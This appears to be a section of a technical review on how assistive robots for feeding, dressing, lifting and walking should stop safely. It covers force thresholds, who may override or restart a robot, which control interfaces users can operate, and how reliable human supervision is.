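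Wheels avoid much of this dilemma. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and pose a greater safety risk near people than similar robots on wheels. Legs help with stairs, but fetching a phone or serving soup in a flat rarely requires them. A robot with a wide, heavy wheeled base and brakes on its arm joints can stay where it is if it loses power while carrying a bowl.

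## Stopping while holding or touching a person

Staying still is often safe for a robot carrying a bowl, but a robot holding a person may hurt them by staying still or by letting go. The minimum-risk condition therefore depends on the task and how much of it the robot has completed.

### Five responses in four situations

A robot that breaks off a task has five basic options. It can freeze in place, go limp so that its joints give way, retrace its path, release what it is holding, or complete the movement.

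| | Spoon in the mouth | Arm halfway through a sleeve | Person lifted off a bed | Leg in mid-step in a wearable robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Spoon stays between the teeth | Sleeve stays tight | Person stays up, safe for a short time | User balances on one leg |
| Go limp | Robot's weight presses on the mouth | Robot's weight pulls on the sleeve | Person falls | Knee buckles |
| Retreat | Mouth is clear | Caught cloth drags on the arm | Safe if the bed is still underneath | Foot moves back while the body moves forward |
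| Release | Spoon is loose in the mouth | Arm is free | Person falls | User loses support |
| Complete | Spoon pushes in further | Sleeve pulls harder on a snag | Safe if the wheelchair is underneath | Both feet reach the ground |
| Usually least harmful | Retreat | Release | Freeze, then lower | Complete, then lock the knees |

Withdrawing the spoon is a suitable way to stop during feeding, because a coughing user needs a clear mouth and the spoon has only a short way to travel. If the user has bitten down on the spoon, however, pulling would strain the teeth, so the arm should carry its own weight, follow the user's head and wait for the bite to loosen. Letting go of the spoon is little help to a user who cannot lift a hand to remove it.

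The best response to a stop signal can change as the robot moves a few centimetres. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a feeding robot that uses wearable sensors to time its approach. Participants accidentally stopped the arm by opening their mouths as the spoon came near, so the researchers made the robot finish its approach once it was within 5 cm of the mouth. This is a sensible way to handle mistaken stop signals, but the robot should still break off the approach if the contact force rises or the user starts to cough.

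A sleeve is different because a full retreat can drag bunched fabric back along the arm, although backing up slightly may free a cuff caught on a thumb. Opening the gripper stops the robot's pull at once and leaves the user partly dressed but unhurt. However, if the robot is also holding up the user's arm, letting go would drop it.

Going limp is the worst way for a robot to stop while it is holding a person in the air. Someone who falls 30 cm onto a mattress lands a quarter of a second later at 2.4 m/s, too soon for a caregiver to react. Brakes that close without power can hold the person, but only temporarily, because the straps or arms press on the skin and may restrict breathing. The robot should then lower the person onto the bed or wheelchair if either is underneath, and otherwise keep holding until it can reach one. It also needs a way to lower the person slowly by hand if the power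 does not return.

### How an arm yields and retreats

To respond to contact, a robot first has to measure it. Some arms have a force sensor at the wrist, while others estimate the force from the torque in their joints, which is noisier. A compliant controller then makes the arm yield when someone pushes it, as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned position:

$$F = K(x_p - x) - Dv$$

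Here $F$ is the force the arm applies, $x_p$ is its planned position, $x$ is its actual position and $v$ is its speed. $K$ is the spring's stiffness and $D$ is the damper's strength. If $K$ is 200 N/m, a user who holds the arm 5 cm away from its planned position feels 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water. At 2,000 N/m, the user would feel 100 N at the same distance.

Yielding is especially useful when the learned policy is slow. The policy in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes about a second to choose each movement. A user who lowers their arm at 30 cm/s moves it 30 cm in that time, and compliance lets the gripper partly follow the arm before the next decision. With a stiffness of 200 N/m and no slack in the sleeve, the force would reach 18 N after 9 cm. Hao and colleagues ended a trial at that force, or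 whenever the participant asked.

In 264 trials, the robot pulled a sleeve onto the arms of 12 people aged 21 to 39 while they waved, scratched their heads or used a phone. With the robot's policy, the sleeve covered 85% of the arm's length on average. This fell to 60% when participants lowered their arm, and in one case the garment caught under the elbow. The camera could hardly see the arm beneath the cloth, and some participants pulled the gripper down with considerable force.

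Predicting the force barely improved coverage in simulation. With a filter that rejected movements likely to pull too hard, a policy covered 37% of the upper arm, compared with 36% without the filter. A policy that also learned from force readings covered 64%. Hao and colleagues explain that a filter cannot predict the force well without information about where the arm will go next.

Compliance is also a disadvantage when the robot has to carry something. A person's arm weighing 34 N, typical for a 70 kg adult, would make a robot with a stiffness of 200 N/m sag by 17 cm unless the controller allowed for the weight. In *Physical Twins*, Peiros, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that compliant control can leave a robot too weak to move limbs or transfer patients. They argue that robots should instead learn to recognise the end of a joint's range from rising resistance, as human caregivers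 do.

Researchers built a mechanical shoulder with adjustable limits so that robots could practise without risk to people. A robot arm could detect these limits and lift the shoulder from under the armpit. The device is useful for early tests, but it produces only small forces and cannot show whether a real lift would hurt.

A feeding robot can retreat by recording its positions as it moves the spoon in, then replaying them slowly in reverse. That path was free a moment ago, but if the user has since turned their head, following it may press the spoon against a tooth. The arm should therefore stay compliant as it retreats, and slow down or wait if the contact force rises.

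### Choosing a force threshold

Compliance alone does not limit force, because the planned position can keep moving into the person, stretching the imaginary spring further. A robot also needs a force threshold at which it stops. The thresholds in use range from 3 N in the in-mouth feeding study described earlier to 65 N for a breakaway spoon.

Chang, Yow and colleagues designed this spoon because sensors can be inaccurate and software slow (*Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, 2025). Its 3D-printed holder snaps at a thin slot if the robot hits the user too hard. They took the 65 N from the ISO 15066 limit for contact between a collaborative robot and a person's face. In drop tests, the chosen design broke at about that force, and a deeper slot lowered the breaking force to 45 N. The holder also had to withstand at least 25 N, two and a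 half times the force they measured when scooping dry beans.

The holder protects against sudden blows but not slow pressure. A robot could press a spoon against someone's gums with 60 N indefinitely without breaking the holder. The holder is a good last resort if the software also has a much lower force limit, but when it breaks, it leaves a loose spoon in or near the mouth.

A single force value is also a poor guide to injury. If 18 N is spread over 50 cm² of sleeve, the pressure is 3.6 kPa, but if a cuff concentrates it on 1 cm² of thumb, the pressure is 50 times as high. A force sensor in the gripper gives the same reading in both cases. Duration matters too, because a weak force can become uncomfortable if it lasts. For this reason, *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* (2025) measured both the peak force and the sum of forces over time as a simulated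 mouth closed on a spoon. A robot should therefore have one limit for brief peaks and a lower one for sustained pressure.

### A dressing robot that pauses, asks and recovers

Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, built a more complete response to snagged clothing and pain. They started from an earlier hazard analysis that used two systematic methods, SHARD and STPA, to identify how dressing could go wrong. This analysis led to requirements for the robot to monitor force, follow the user's movements, avoid collisions and abort safely if a problem persisted. But it was based on simplified dressing scenarios, so the team also studied how one person dresses another.

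In 28 trials, an occupational therapist used a handheld device that measured force to pull a sleeve over the left arms of seven healthy people. The participants held their arms in four postures that stiff muscles can cause after a stroke. The researchers introduced disruptions to see how the therapist would adapt. They set two thresholds, 15 N and 35 N, based on the forces that participants found comfortable. Forces up to 15 N count as normal, forces from 15 to 35 N as a possible snag, and forces above 35 N as hazardous.

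When the force passes 35 N, the robot responds in stages:

1. It pauses and becomes compliant, which reduces the tension.
2. It asks the user, through a text chatbot, whether they can free the garment.
3. If they can, it waits for them to confirm that they have done so and then continues. Otherwise, it can pull back and try a slightly different path.
4. If the user gives up or the robot's own attempts take more than 40 seconds, it aborts and returns to its starting position.

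If the user reports pain, the robot pauses and offers to continue more gently or stop. It slows down each time the user asks for gentler movement, and aborts if the user asks again when it is already at minimum speed.

The researchers tested these responses on a robot arm that followed programmed waypoints, not a learned policy. They created snags deliberately, for instance by trapping fabric against the robot's frame:

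| Condition | Trials | Snags above 35 N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| User helps | 12 | 31 | 25 resolved, 6 aborts |
| Robot recovers alone | 9 | 23 | 20 resolved, 3 timeouts |
| User reports pain | 3 | Not tested | 1 completed, 2 aborts |
| Emergency stop only | 3 | 19 to 21 per trial | User pressed the button every time |

Recovery took about seven seconds on average, with or without the user's help. Rafiq and colleagues conclude that difficult snags need human help, but their figures don't show an advantage for asking, since the robot resolved 87% of snags alone and 81% with the user. Half of the trials in which the user helped were aborted before the sleeve was finished, although the researchers were causing far more snags than one would expect in normal dressing.

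When participants had only an emergency stop, forces reached 40 to 60 N before they pressed it. This shows that automatic force monitoring is useful, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the system. A robot that only halted at 35 N would also have prevented most of the excess force, and the study did not test one.

In the logged snags, the force took three to eight seconds to rise from 15 to 35 N, which was enough time for the robot to slow down before it had to pause. In one logged recovery that failed, the robot opened its gripper about six seconds before it moved away. This order is right because a robot that retreated while still gripping the sleeve would pull the user's arm along.

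The response to pain is less convincing. In the trial that Rafiq and colleagues describe in detail, the robot slowed down but kept applying the same force. Slower movement gives the user more time to object, but it does not relieve pain caused by the shoulder's position or a tight sleeve. The robot should also reduce its pull or let the arm return to an easier position.

The robot trials had only two participants, both healthy members of the research group. They could free a snag with the other hand, understand the chatbot's questions and press a button, which many people who need help with dressing cannot do. The thresholds also came from healthy people, so 35 N could be far too high for someone with a painful shoulder. Rafiq and colleagues intend to adjust the thresholds for older people and stroke patients.

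### A caregiving robot that takes account of its surroundings

*Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, June 2026) describes E²-CARE, a system that addresses more varied situations. It continuously updates a map of the people, the objects and the robot's own parts. Fixed safety rules, such as a minimum distance from people, always apply. A language model adds preferences for the situation, such as not blocking the user's view of the television, and the robot may give up these preferences if necessary. A safety filter based on barrier functions then adjusts each movement.

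When the robot has to touch someone, for example to put food in their mouth, it switches to a compliant controller. If the force passes a limit, the robot makes a protective stop, which Wu and colleagues call an emergency stop.

In simulated homes, the robot met all its rules and preferences in 90% of time steps when feeding someone with other people present, but in only 66% when bathing someone in bed. Even with perfect information about the scene, the figure for bathing was 74%. These results suggest that tasks with prolonged contact are harder, but they don't measure how often the robot was dangerous, because they include preferences that it is allowed to break.

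The user study covered feeding and preparing food, with five people per scenario, aged 20 to 26. Participants who ate with the robot rated it as safer and more appropriate than a version without the added rules. These ratings reflect how safe young adults felt and can't establish how often the robot would injure someone frail. Wu and colleagues also note that their rules must hold throughout each skill. They leave for later work rules that change partway through, as they should when a spoon passes the lips.

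### When a wearable robot loses power

Stopping a powered leg brace, or exoskeleton, can itself cause an accident. The US Food and Drug Administration lists nine risks of these devices, and *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* notes that one of them covers both unintended movement and unexpected stoppage.

VariLeg, a research exoskeleton for people with paraplegia, collapses when someone cuts the power. In *Development of VariLeg, an exoskeleton with variable stiffness actuation*, Schrade, Dätwyler and colleagues (2018) trained staff to guide the user to the ground. The robot weighs 35 kg and its two users weighed 78 and 85 kg, so staff had to control the descent of up to 120 kg. Nobody fell in 95 training sessions, but staff prevented three falls. This arrangement is reasonable in a clinic, but not for someone walking alone at home.

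ReWalk, a commercial exoskeleton, performs what its maker calls a "graceful collapse" if the user loses balance or the power fails. According to the FDA summary republished by Innolitics, its second battery allows at least 15 more minutes of walking, and the user can switch to manual control if the main computer fails. The patent *US 12,390,390 B2* (USPTO, 2025) extends controlled collapse to electrical, software and mechanical faults. Short-circuiting the motors makes them resist being turned, which can slow a collapse without a battery.

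Other designs keep the user standing. The joints in *A Muscle-First, Electromechanical Hybrid Gait Restoration System* lock when they have no power, so a sudden failure does not make the legs fold. The hydraulic exoskeleton in *A muscle-driven approach to restore stepping with an exoskeleton* turns into a passive walking brace. The passive brace seems the best of these options because the user may still be able to walk to a chair.

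Locking is less safe mid-step. The leg on the ground should lock, but if the raised leg also locks with its knee bent, the user has to balance on one foot with crutches. While any power remains, it is usually safer to put the raised foot down before locking both knees. Without power, the raised leg should swing down against some resistance while the standing leg stays locked.

An exoskeleton should not complete a step, however, if something is blocking the leg. The exoskeleton in *The effects of gait training using powered lower limb exoskeleton robot* checks whether the motor current rises sharply during a step, which may mean that the foot has hit the ground or a muscle spasm is resisting the movement. It also checks the tilt of the user's trunk before the next step. The exoskeleton in *Hybrid FES-robot cooperative control of ambulatory gait rehabilitation exoskeleton* locks the knee if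 it goes past its limit and then moves it back to a safe position.

Exoskeletons that balance without crutches are harder to stop safely. *Bioinspired Postural Controllers for a Locked-Ankle Exoskeleton Targeting Complete SCI Users* states that its device has no stable position after a failure and that the user could not use crutches to recover. It suggests duplicating critical parts to keep the device working, or adding an airbag. In the trials in *Feedback Control of an Exoskeleton for Paraplegics* (2018), two assistants walked beside each user, and a cable connected the exoskeleton to an overhead rail.

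### When the user cannot feel or report pain

Schrade and colleagues point out that people with paraplegia typically cannot feel pain in the affected parts of the body, yet many safety measures assume that the user will object if something hurts. Their team built in mechanical stops to prevent the joints from overextending and kept users seated for their first 20 minutes in the device. Staff checked users' skin for pressure marks after those 20 minutes and after every later session.

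*Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* reports that one participant broke both heel bones after two familiarisation sessions and one training session, although a physiotherapist had screened them thoroughly. The exact cause is uncertain, but long-term paralysis weakens bones. The force on the heel in such a device is typically only about a third of body weight, so a force limit based on healthy people would probably not have stopped the robot.

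It is hard to say how common such injuries are. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* found that only 36 of 87 studies gave any information about adverse effects. Some of the harm does not come from the motors. In *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability*, people had 17 adverse events in 100 sessions with a powered exoskeleton and 31 in 100 sessions with unpowered braces, mostly skin damage and pain.

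Sensors can provide some of the warning that pain normally provides. Pressure pads inside the cuffs could show where the load is and how long it has lasted, and joint sensors can detect overextension before a ligament tears. But these sensors can't measure how much load a particular bone or patch of skin can bear, so that information has to come from medical examinations, which must be repeated as the user's condition changes. Sensor readings can also be ambiguous. Rising resistance in a shoulder may mean that the joint has reached its limit or that a muscle has gone into spasm, and continuing to push could cause injury in either case.

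Other users feel pain but cannot report it, for example because of dementia or a stroke that affected their speech. If the robot asks whether something hurts and gets no reply, it should not treat the silence as a "no". If it is pulling on a sleeve, it can ease the tension, open the gripper and call a caregiver. If it is holding a person in the air, it has to lower them to a safe surface before it waits for an answer.

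## Forms of human override and who may use them

Human override is any human action that takes precedence over the robot's own decision. This excludes protective stops, which the safety system triggers, and answers to the robot's questions, because the robot has already left those decisions to the person. Override is most useful for problems the robot has not detected, such as when the user has a sore shoulder or does not want any more soup.

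### From a veto to full takeover

The forms below run from the least to the most control for the person:

| Form | What the person does | What the robot still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Rejects an action before it starts | What to propose next | The user rejects the carrot that the arm is about to pick up |
| Pause | Interrupts the movement | How to carry on afterwards | The user keeps the arm over the bowl while talking |
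| Stop | Ends the movement | How to reach a safe state | The user starts to cough and ends the approach |
| Correction | Pushes the arm or says what to change | The rest of the movement | The user says "a bit lower" |
| Shared control | Steers while the robot adds its own commands | Part of each movement | The user steers the fork and the robot lines it up with a potato |
| Full takeover | Commands every movement | Nothing, apart from safety limits | The user steers the spoon all the way to the mouth |

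A veto that expires gives the user only weak protection. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot that two people with limited movement used for six meals at home. The arm picks up the next piece of food unless the user intervenes within ten seconds. One user raised the limit to 100 seconds during a meal with company, but still kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation. Treating silence as consent is reasonable when the robot is picking up food, but not when it is about to touch someone's face. By default, the robot waits for the user to open their mouth before it brings the food close.

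The user can correct the robot most directly by pushing its arm. FEAST's arm is compliant when it places food inside the mouth, so the user can push it away with little force. But if a compliant arm returns to its planned path as soon as the user lets go, the push overrides the robot only briefly. The controller should therefore treat a sustained push as a reason to change the plan.

Spoken corrections need no strength, but they can be slow. One FEAST user wanted to press a button at the end of each sip and have the robot detect the end of each bite automatically. The language model that turned requests into settings kept changing the wrong tools, and the user needed five requests and two questions to get the right result. Such a long exchange is tolerable when setting a preference but too slow to stop a spoon that is about to hit a tooth.

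Full takeover is sometimes the safer choice. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a feeding robot that a man with quadriplegia used at home for ten meals. In poor lighting, the robot could not detect his face reliably, and he did not want it near his eyes, so he steered it himself. He chose a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth, which reduced the takeover to one button press.

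### Why blending commands is not override

In shared control, the robot often combines the person's command $u_h$ with its own command $u_r$:

$$u = \alpha u_h + (1-\alpha)u_r$$

The human weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot is advancing the spoon at 0.1 m/s, and the user commands a retreat at 0.1 m/s. With a weight of 0.5, the result is

$$0.5 \times (-0.1) + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0$$

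The spoon stops where it is, perhaps between the user's teeth, although the user has told it to back away. It retreats only if

$$\alpha > \frac{|u_r|}{|u_h| + |u_r|}$$

A user whose weak movements command a retreat at only 0.05 m/s would need a weight above two thirds. Blending can therefore give the weakest users the least influence. A stop or retreat counts as override only if it bypasses the blend, which means setting $\alpha$ to 1.

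Shared control is still useful for ordinary work. *Towards Wearable Interfaces for Robotic Caregiving* (Padmanabha, Majidi and Erickson, 2025) reports that one man with quadriplegia fetched a drink can in 70% less time with shared control. His ratings of mental demand and effort each fell by four points on a seven-point scale. The paper also notes that more robot autonomy often reduces the user's sense of control, so its system, Driver Assistance, automates only certain joints.

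The system must also infer which object the user wants. It scores each object as $1/(1+5d)$, where $d$ is the object's distance from the gripper, and selects the one with the highest score (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Independence in the Home*). This is always the nearest object, whichever way the user is steering. If the user backed away from a hot mug with the assistance switched on, the system would still treat the mug as the target until another object was closer.

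### Why a red button fails many users

An emergency button that suits a factory worker with a free hand may not suit someone who uses an assistive robot. The man who tested Driver Assistance cannot speak and can bend his left thumb just enough to click a mouse. Another user might be strong enough to press a button but slide down in the wheelchair until it is out of reach, or hit it by accident during a spasm.

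A stop button within easy reach can also get in the robot's way. In Nanavati and colleagues' home study, the button, a laptop and a mouth joystick left the arm so little room that the user compared its movements to threading a needle.

Feeding robots tested outside the laboratory offer several ways to intervene. Nanavati and colleagues first tested theirs with six people, who each ate a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. Each user had an emergency button within reach and a phone app that could pause the arm, send it back or redirect it. The users themselves resolved 47 of the 71 problems that arose, such as missed bites and mistaken taps, and researchers dealt with the other 24.

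A separate program checks 60 times a second that the button and the force sensor are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. If no "all clear" message arrives for half a second, the arm stops. At its top speed near the mouth, 12 cm/s, it could travel 6 cm in that time. The arm also stops if it meets more than 1 N of force while approaching the face.

Jenamani and colleagues gave the user one button for emergencies and another for ordinary commands, and gave the experimenter a separate emergency button. Only the experimenter could use the arm's built-in emergency stop. Researchers had to intervene eight times because of problems with the web app, and seven of those problems came from a network fault that intermittently blocked commands. The same fault could block an on-screen pause, so users also need a stop that works without the app.

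A user who can stop a robot arm may not be able to restart it. Nanavati and colleagues compared eight feeding robots and found that users could stop all of them but restart only six. A user who stopped one of the other two would need someone else's help to finish the meal.

### Switches, voice and wearable sensors

Several studies give figures for the alternatives. Nanavati and colleagues measured touch, a mouth joystick and voice. Padmanabha and colleagues tested the head-worn sensor, and Jenamani and colleagues tested gestures. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested muscle signals.

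| Control | Speed | False triggers | Missed triggers and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch or stylus | About 6 s to choose a bite | Mistaken taps, no rate given | Needs some arm movement |
| Mouth joystick | 10 s to choose a bite | Not measured | Unusable while chewing or talking |
| Voice | 22 s to choose a bite | Not measured | Unusable while chewing or while others talk |
| Head tilt | 20 commands per second | Not measured | Needs reliable head control |
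| Head or mouth gesture | 5 s for a held gesture | Leaning forward to sip counted as a nod | 83% accuracy for two custom gestures, with false and missed triggers combined |
| Muscle signals | 0.24 to 0.44 s | Rare, mostly small movements | Recognition worsens if the sensors shift |

The first three times are medians for choosing a piece of food on a phone screen, and only one person used voice and one used the joystick. Stopping should be quicker, particularly by voice, because voice control works much better for pressing buttons than for selecting points in a picture.

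Voice and mouth controls are hardest to use when a feeding robot is most dangerous. The joystick user had to click by sucking air through a straw, which could make someone with food in their mouth choke. The voice user typically chewed for about 30 seconds, then waited for a gap in the conversation before sending the arm away. A user who is coughing may be unable to use either control.

A head-worn sensor still works when the user's mouth is full. In Padmanabha and colleagues' home study, the robot moved only while the user's head was tilted more than 10 degrees from its starting position, so straightening the head stopped it. But if the user fell asleep and their head slumped forward, the sensor could keep sending a command. The user could click into an idle mode in which head movements had no effect, but they had to be awake and able to move their thumb to do so.

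Eye control is appealing for people who can move little else, but it usually requires a screen and precise cursor control. None of the three feeding robots that Jenamani and colleagues compared supported eye gaze, and these studies provide no rates of false or missed stops for eye control.

Gestures have to suit the individual. One FEAST user leaned down to drink, and the robot registered this as a nod and moved away too soon. Another expected that talking would accidentally trigger the open-mouth signal, so he created a new gesture, holding his mouth open for five seconds. In a test with three people imitating limited movement, detectors adjusted to each person had an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.63 without adjustment.

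A five-second gesture is a sensible way to start an approach, but using it to stop one is dangerous because a spoon moving at 10 cm/s would travel 50 cm in that time. A mistaken start can injure the user, while a mistaken stop is usually only a nuisance, so the system should require strong evidence from a sensor to start a movement and much weaker evidence from the same sensor to stop it.

Combining controls can reduce missed stops, but only if no single problem disables them all. Coughing could easily disable a head switch and a voice command at once, so a thumb switch or a caregiver's button may be a better backup for either.

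Some wearable systems respond without a deliberate command. *WAFFLE* pauses feeding when its sensors detect chewing. Fifteen people tried it alone and in company, and judged the timing appropriate in 28 of 30 ratings, compared with 21 of 30 for fixed intervals. This could help people who find deliberate control difficult. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) points out that triggering each bite by hand is challenging for users with cognitive disabilities. But the robot can misinterpret the user's behaviour, so the user still needs a way to override it.

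### Muscle signals

People with paralysed hands may still produce faint electrical signals in their forearm muscles when they try to move. Yang and colleagues recorded these signals with fabric sleeves containing 128 electrodes per arm. In tests with two people with quadriplegia, the software recognised their intended gestures with up to 98% accuracy. One of them also used the system at home in a 12-day study.

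The software classifies the signals every 40 milliseconds, or 25 times a second, so even at 98% accuracy the robot would get a wrong command every two seconds on average. Yang and colleagues therefore require at least 6 of the last 11 classifications to agree. Six classifications take 240 milliseconds and eleven take 440, which explains the delay. A spoon moving at 10 cm/s would travel between 2.4 and 4.4 cm before a new command took effect.

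The software treats any uncertain signal as "rest", which reduces unintended movement. This is a good default when the robot is over a table, but a user trying to get a spoon out of their mouth may need the robot to keep moving. The sleeves slip and their contact with the skin changes, so the researchers retrained the software a median of twice a day over more than four hours. A home user would need a way to notice that recognition had worsened before relying on it to stop the robot.

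### Brain signals and GUARDIAN

Brain signals could help people who have no reliable muscle signals, but are much harder to decode. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) presents GUARDIAN, which checks a decoded command before a robot acts on it.

The GUARDIAN study used recordings of 5,184 trials in which nine people imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. The four movements stood for the commands grasp, release, move and rotate. GUARDIAN halts if the decoder's confidence is too low, the signal contains too much interference or the decoded command keeps changing. It also checks whether the object is within reach and whether the action is safe and possible in the current state.

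GUARDIAN had a "safety rate" of 94 to 97% with four different decoders, although the decoders correctly identified the imagined movement in only 27 to 46% of trials. Guessing would be correct in 25% of trials.

The safety rate is the share of trials in which GUARDIAN halted a wrong command or allowed a right one. It does not measure how often a person would be safe. A system that halted every time would score 54 to 73%, because the decoders were wrong that often. GUARDIAN scored higher, but it still halted 52 to 71% of the time.

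With the best decoder, 54% of commands were wrong, GUARDIAN halted 52.3% of all commands, and 5.8% of its decisions were incorrect. From these figures, one can estimate that it allowed a wrong command in about 3.8% of all trials. Since it allowed 47.7% of commands in total, about one allowed command in 13 was wrong. With the other three decoders, the estimate is between one in 10 and one in 12.

A separate noise test raises doubts about how well this would generalise. GUARDIAN's safety rate was 98.1% with noisy signals but only 36.5% with clean ones. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, and suggests that much of its success with noisy signals may come from frequent halting.

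GUARDIAN also gives the user no way to stop the robot, because none of the four imagined movements means "stop". It restricts the user's commands, so it is not a form of human override. Its check takes less than a millisecond, but the recordings do not show how quickly someone could stop a moving arm. Until decoding is far more reliable, a brain-controlled robot needs a separate way for the user to stop it.

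### Who may stop, restart or take over

The user, a caregiver, a relative and a remote operator may give conflicting commands. A good starting rule is that anyone may stop the robot, but only some people may restart it or take over. A needless stop usually does little harm, and the first person to notice a danger may be a visitor who has never used the robot. Restarting is restricted because a mistaken restart can injure someone.

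A "stop" command tells the robot to end the task in the safest way, such as by withdrawing a spoon from the user's mouth. The robot can accept "stop" from any voice, even one on television, but it should accept "start" only from someone with permission. Every control device should be able to stop the arm, but only one at a time should be able to steer it.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of ISO 13482, has separate clauses on restarting, multiple command devices, unauthorised use and data privacy.

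People who are allowed to use a robot need not be allowed to change its safety limits. FEAST users could adjust speed and distance within fixed ranges, and the system rejected an occupational therapist's request to bring a face wipe within 3 cm. But fixed limits can exclude people. One user could not eat comfortably with the fork 7 cm away, so a researcher lowered the limit to 6 cm. A user at home would need a quick way to get such a change approved.

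The strongest reason to give the user the most authority is that the robot acts on their body. A person who cannot feed themselves still has the right to refuse food. Control also matters in daily life. Most of Nanavati and colleagues' participants felt more independent with the robot than with a caregiver, and the man who used it at home found it empowering even though meals took longer.

The argument for protection is that a user may not understand the danger, may be unable to communicate or may be getting weaker from missed meals. Neither argument settles every conflict, as three cases show.

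Suppose a user with dementia presses the stop button whenever the robot brings lunch. The robot should stop each time, because it cannot tell whether the user is confused, in pain or simply not hungry. It should then alert a caregiver that the user has not eaten. The caregiver can find out what is wrong, offer different food or try again later.

The rule protects the user from the robot, but it does not by itself protect them from a caregiver who keeps restarting it. Repeated restarts could pressure the user into giving in, which would defeat their refusal as effectively as ignoring it. The robot should therefore record repeated stops and require a break before another attempt.

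Suppose a user refuses a bite from a feeding robot by closing their mouth, and a caregiver in a hurry presses "continue". If the rule simply lets caregivers restart the robot, the spoon would advance. The rule should also distinguish restarting the machine from consenting to contact. A caregiver may confirm that the area is clear and the arm is working, but the spoon should enter the mouth only after a signal from the user.

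Users may reasonably choose to give up some of these signals. The occupational therapist who tested FEAST got it to bring food towards the mouth without waiting for the mouth to open. A user who finds that gesture tiring might want the same setting, but a caregiver should not be able to switch it on without the user's agreement.

Protection still justifies some overrides. If the user wants another bite but is starting to choke, a caregiver should be able to move the spoon away at once. Moving a robot away from someone usually needs much less justification than moving it towards them. But if someone refuses to be lifted out of a burning room, the danger of leaving them may outweigh the refusal, and a human should make that decision.

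A remote operator can help when no caregiver is nearby, but to see what the robot is doing, they have to see into the home. Yang and colleagues' robot has three cameras, which let its user steer it when it is in another room. Those cameras could also show a remote operator someone undressing, the medicines by the bed or a visitor who hasn't agreed to be on camera.

Hiding camera images from a remote operator protects privacy but can make remote control dangerous. The operator should see only what the task requires, and the robot should disable remote control of the arm whenever that view becomes inadequate. A light or sound should indicate to everyone in the room when someone is watching. The user should be able to end the session at any time, including by covering the camera. If the connection fails, the robot has to reach a safe state without the operator's help.

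If the user has collapsed and cannot answer, an operator who needs fresh permission to turn on the camera may be unable to help. The user could agree in advance to emergency access, with limits on who may use it and for how long. The operator could then check on the user and call for help, but this agreement should not allow the operator to continue lunch.

Private information can also leave the home without a remote operator. FEAST uses a language model to answer questions about its behaviour, and gives the model a log of the user's head position and gestures. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company receives that log. Yang and colleagues used a small, locally run model to answer questions about their interface, so those questions need not be sent elsewhere.

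## Whether human override can be relied on

Human override prevents harm only if the person notices the danger, acts in time and chooses the right action, and the robot complies, even after further learning. If each of these four conditions held in 90% of dangerous situations, independently of the others, override would work in only about two thirds of them. The policy's faults therefore still matter when developers argue that a learned robot is safe enough because a person can always override it.

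### Watching for something that rarely happens

A caregiver supervising a reliable feeding robot has to watch hundreds of uneventful spoonfuls to catch one that goes wrong, and people are bad at this kind of task. In Norman Mackworth's classic experiment, people watched a simulated radar display for infrequent signals, and their accuracy fell markedly within 30 minutes. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes this decline as one of the most robust findings in attention research. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15% drop over half an hour of a monotonous task, and a meal with a feeding robot can easily last that long.

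People also respond more slowly to rare events than to frequent ones. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* cites the 1999 Paddington rail disaster, in which a slow response to a stop signal let a train run another 600 metres into the path of an oncoming one.

Evidence from robots in everyday settings is also discouraging. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and filmed 39 visits. The robot made 43 errors, some of them planned, such as omitting the cup. People visibly reacted to 42 of them, but on average their first reaction came 18.8 seconds after the error became noticeable. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few very long delays probably account for much of that average. People used their phones in 38% of visits, and three of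 the seven who came back paid less attention on later visits.

Nobody had asked these people to supervise the robot, and a missing cup is not dangerous. A caregiver would probably react faster, but may also be cooking or looking after someone else.

A person being fed by a robot has a strong reason to watch the spoon but may still not report a problem. Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024), in *Do Mistakes Matter?*, had a commercial feeding robot make three deliberate errors with each participant. In one, the spoon caught on the bowl and flung food at the person. Asked afterwards whether the robot had performed as expected, eight of nine younger adults mentioned errors, but only four of nine older adults (median age 83) did. Some of the others may have noticed errors without mentioning them, but a system that relies on users to report problems could still miss many.

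### When people trust the robot too much

A person can notice that something is wrong and still follow the robot. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people and then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*). All 26 followed the robot, although half had seen it guide people poorly minutes earlier. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor that the team had not expected everyone to follow it (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*). Following a guide in a staged emergency differs from supervising a feeding arm, but the result shows that one bad experience may not be enough to make people cautious.

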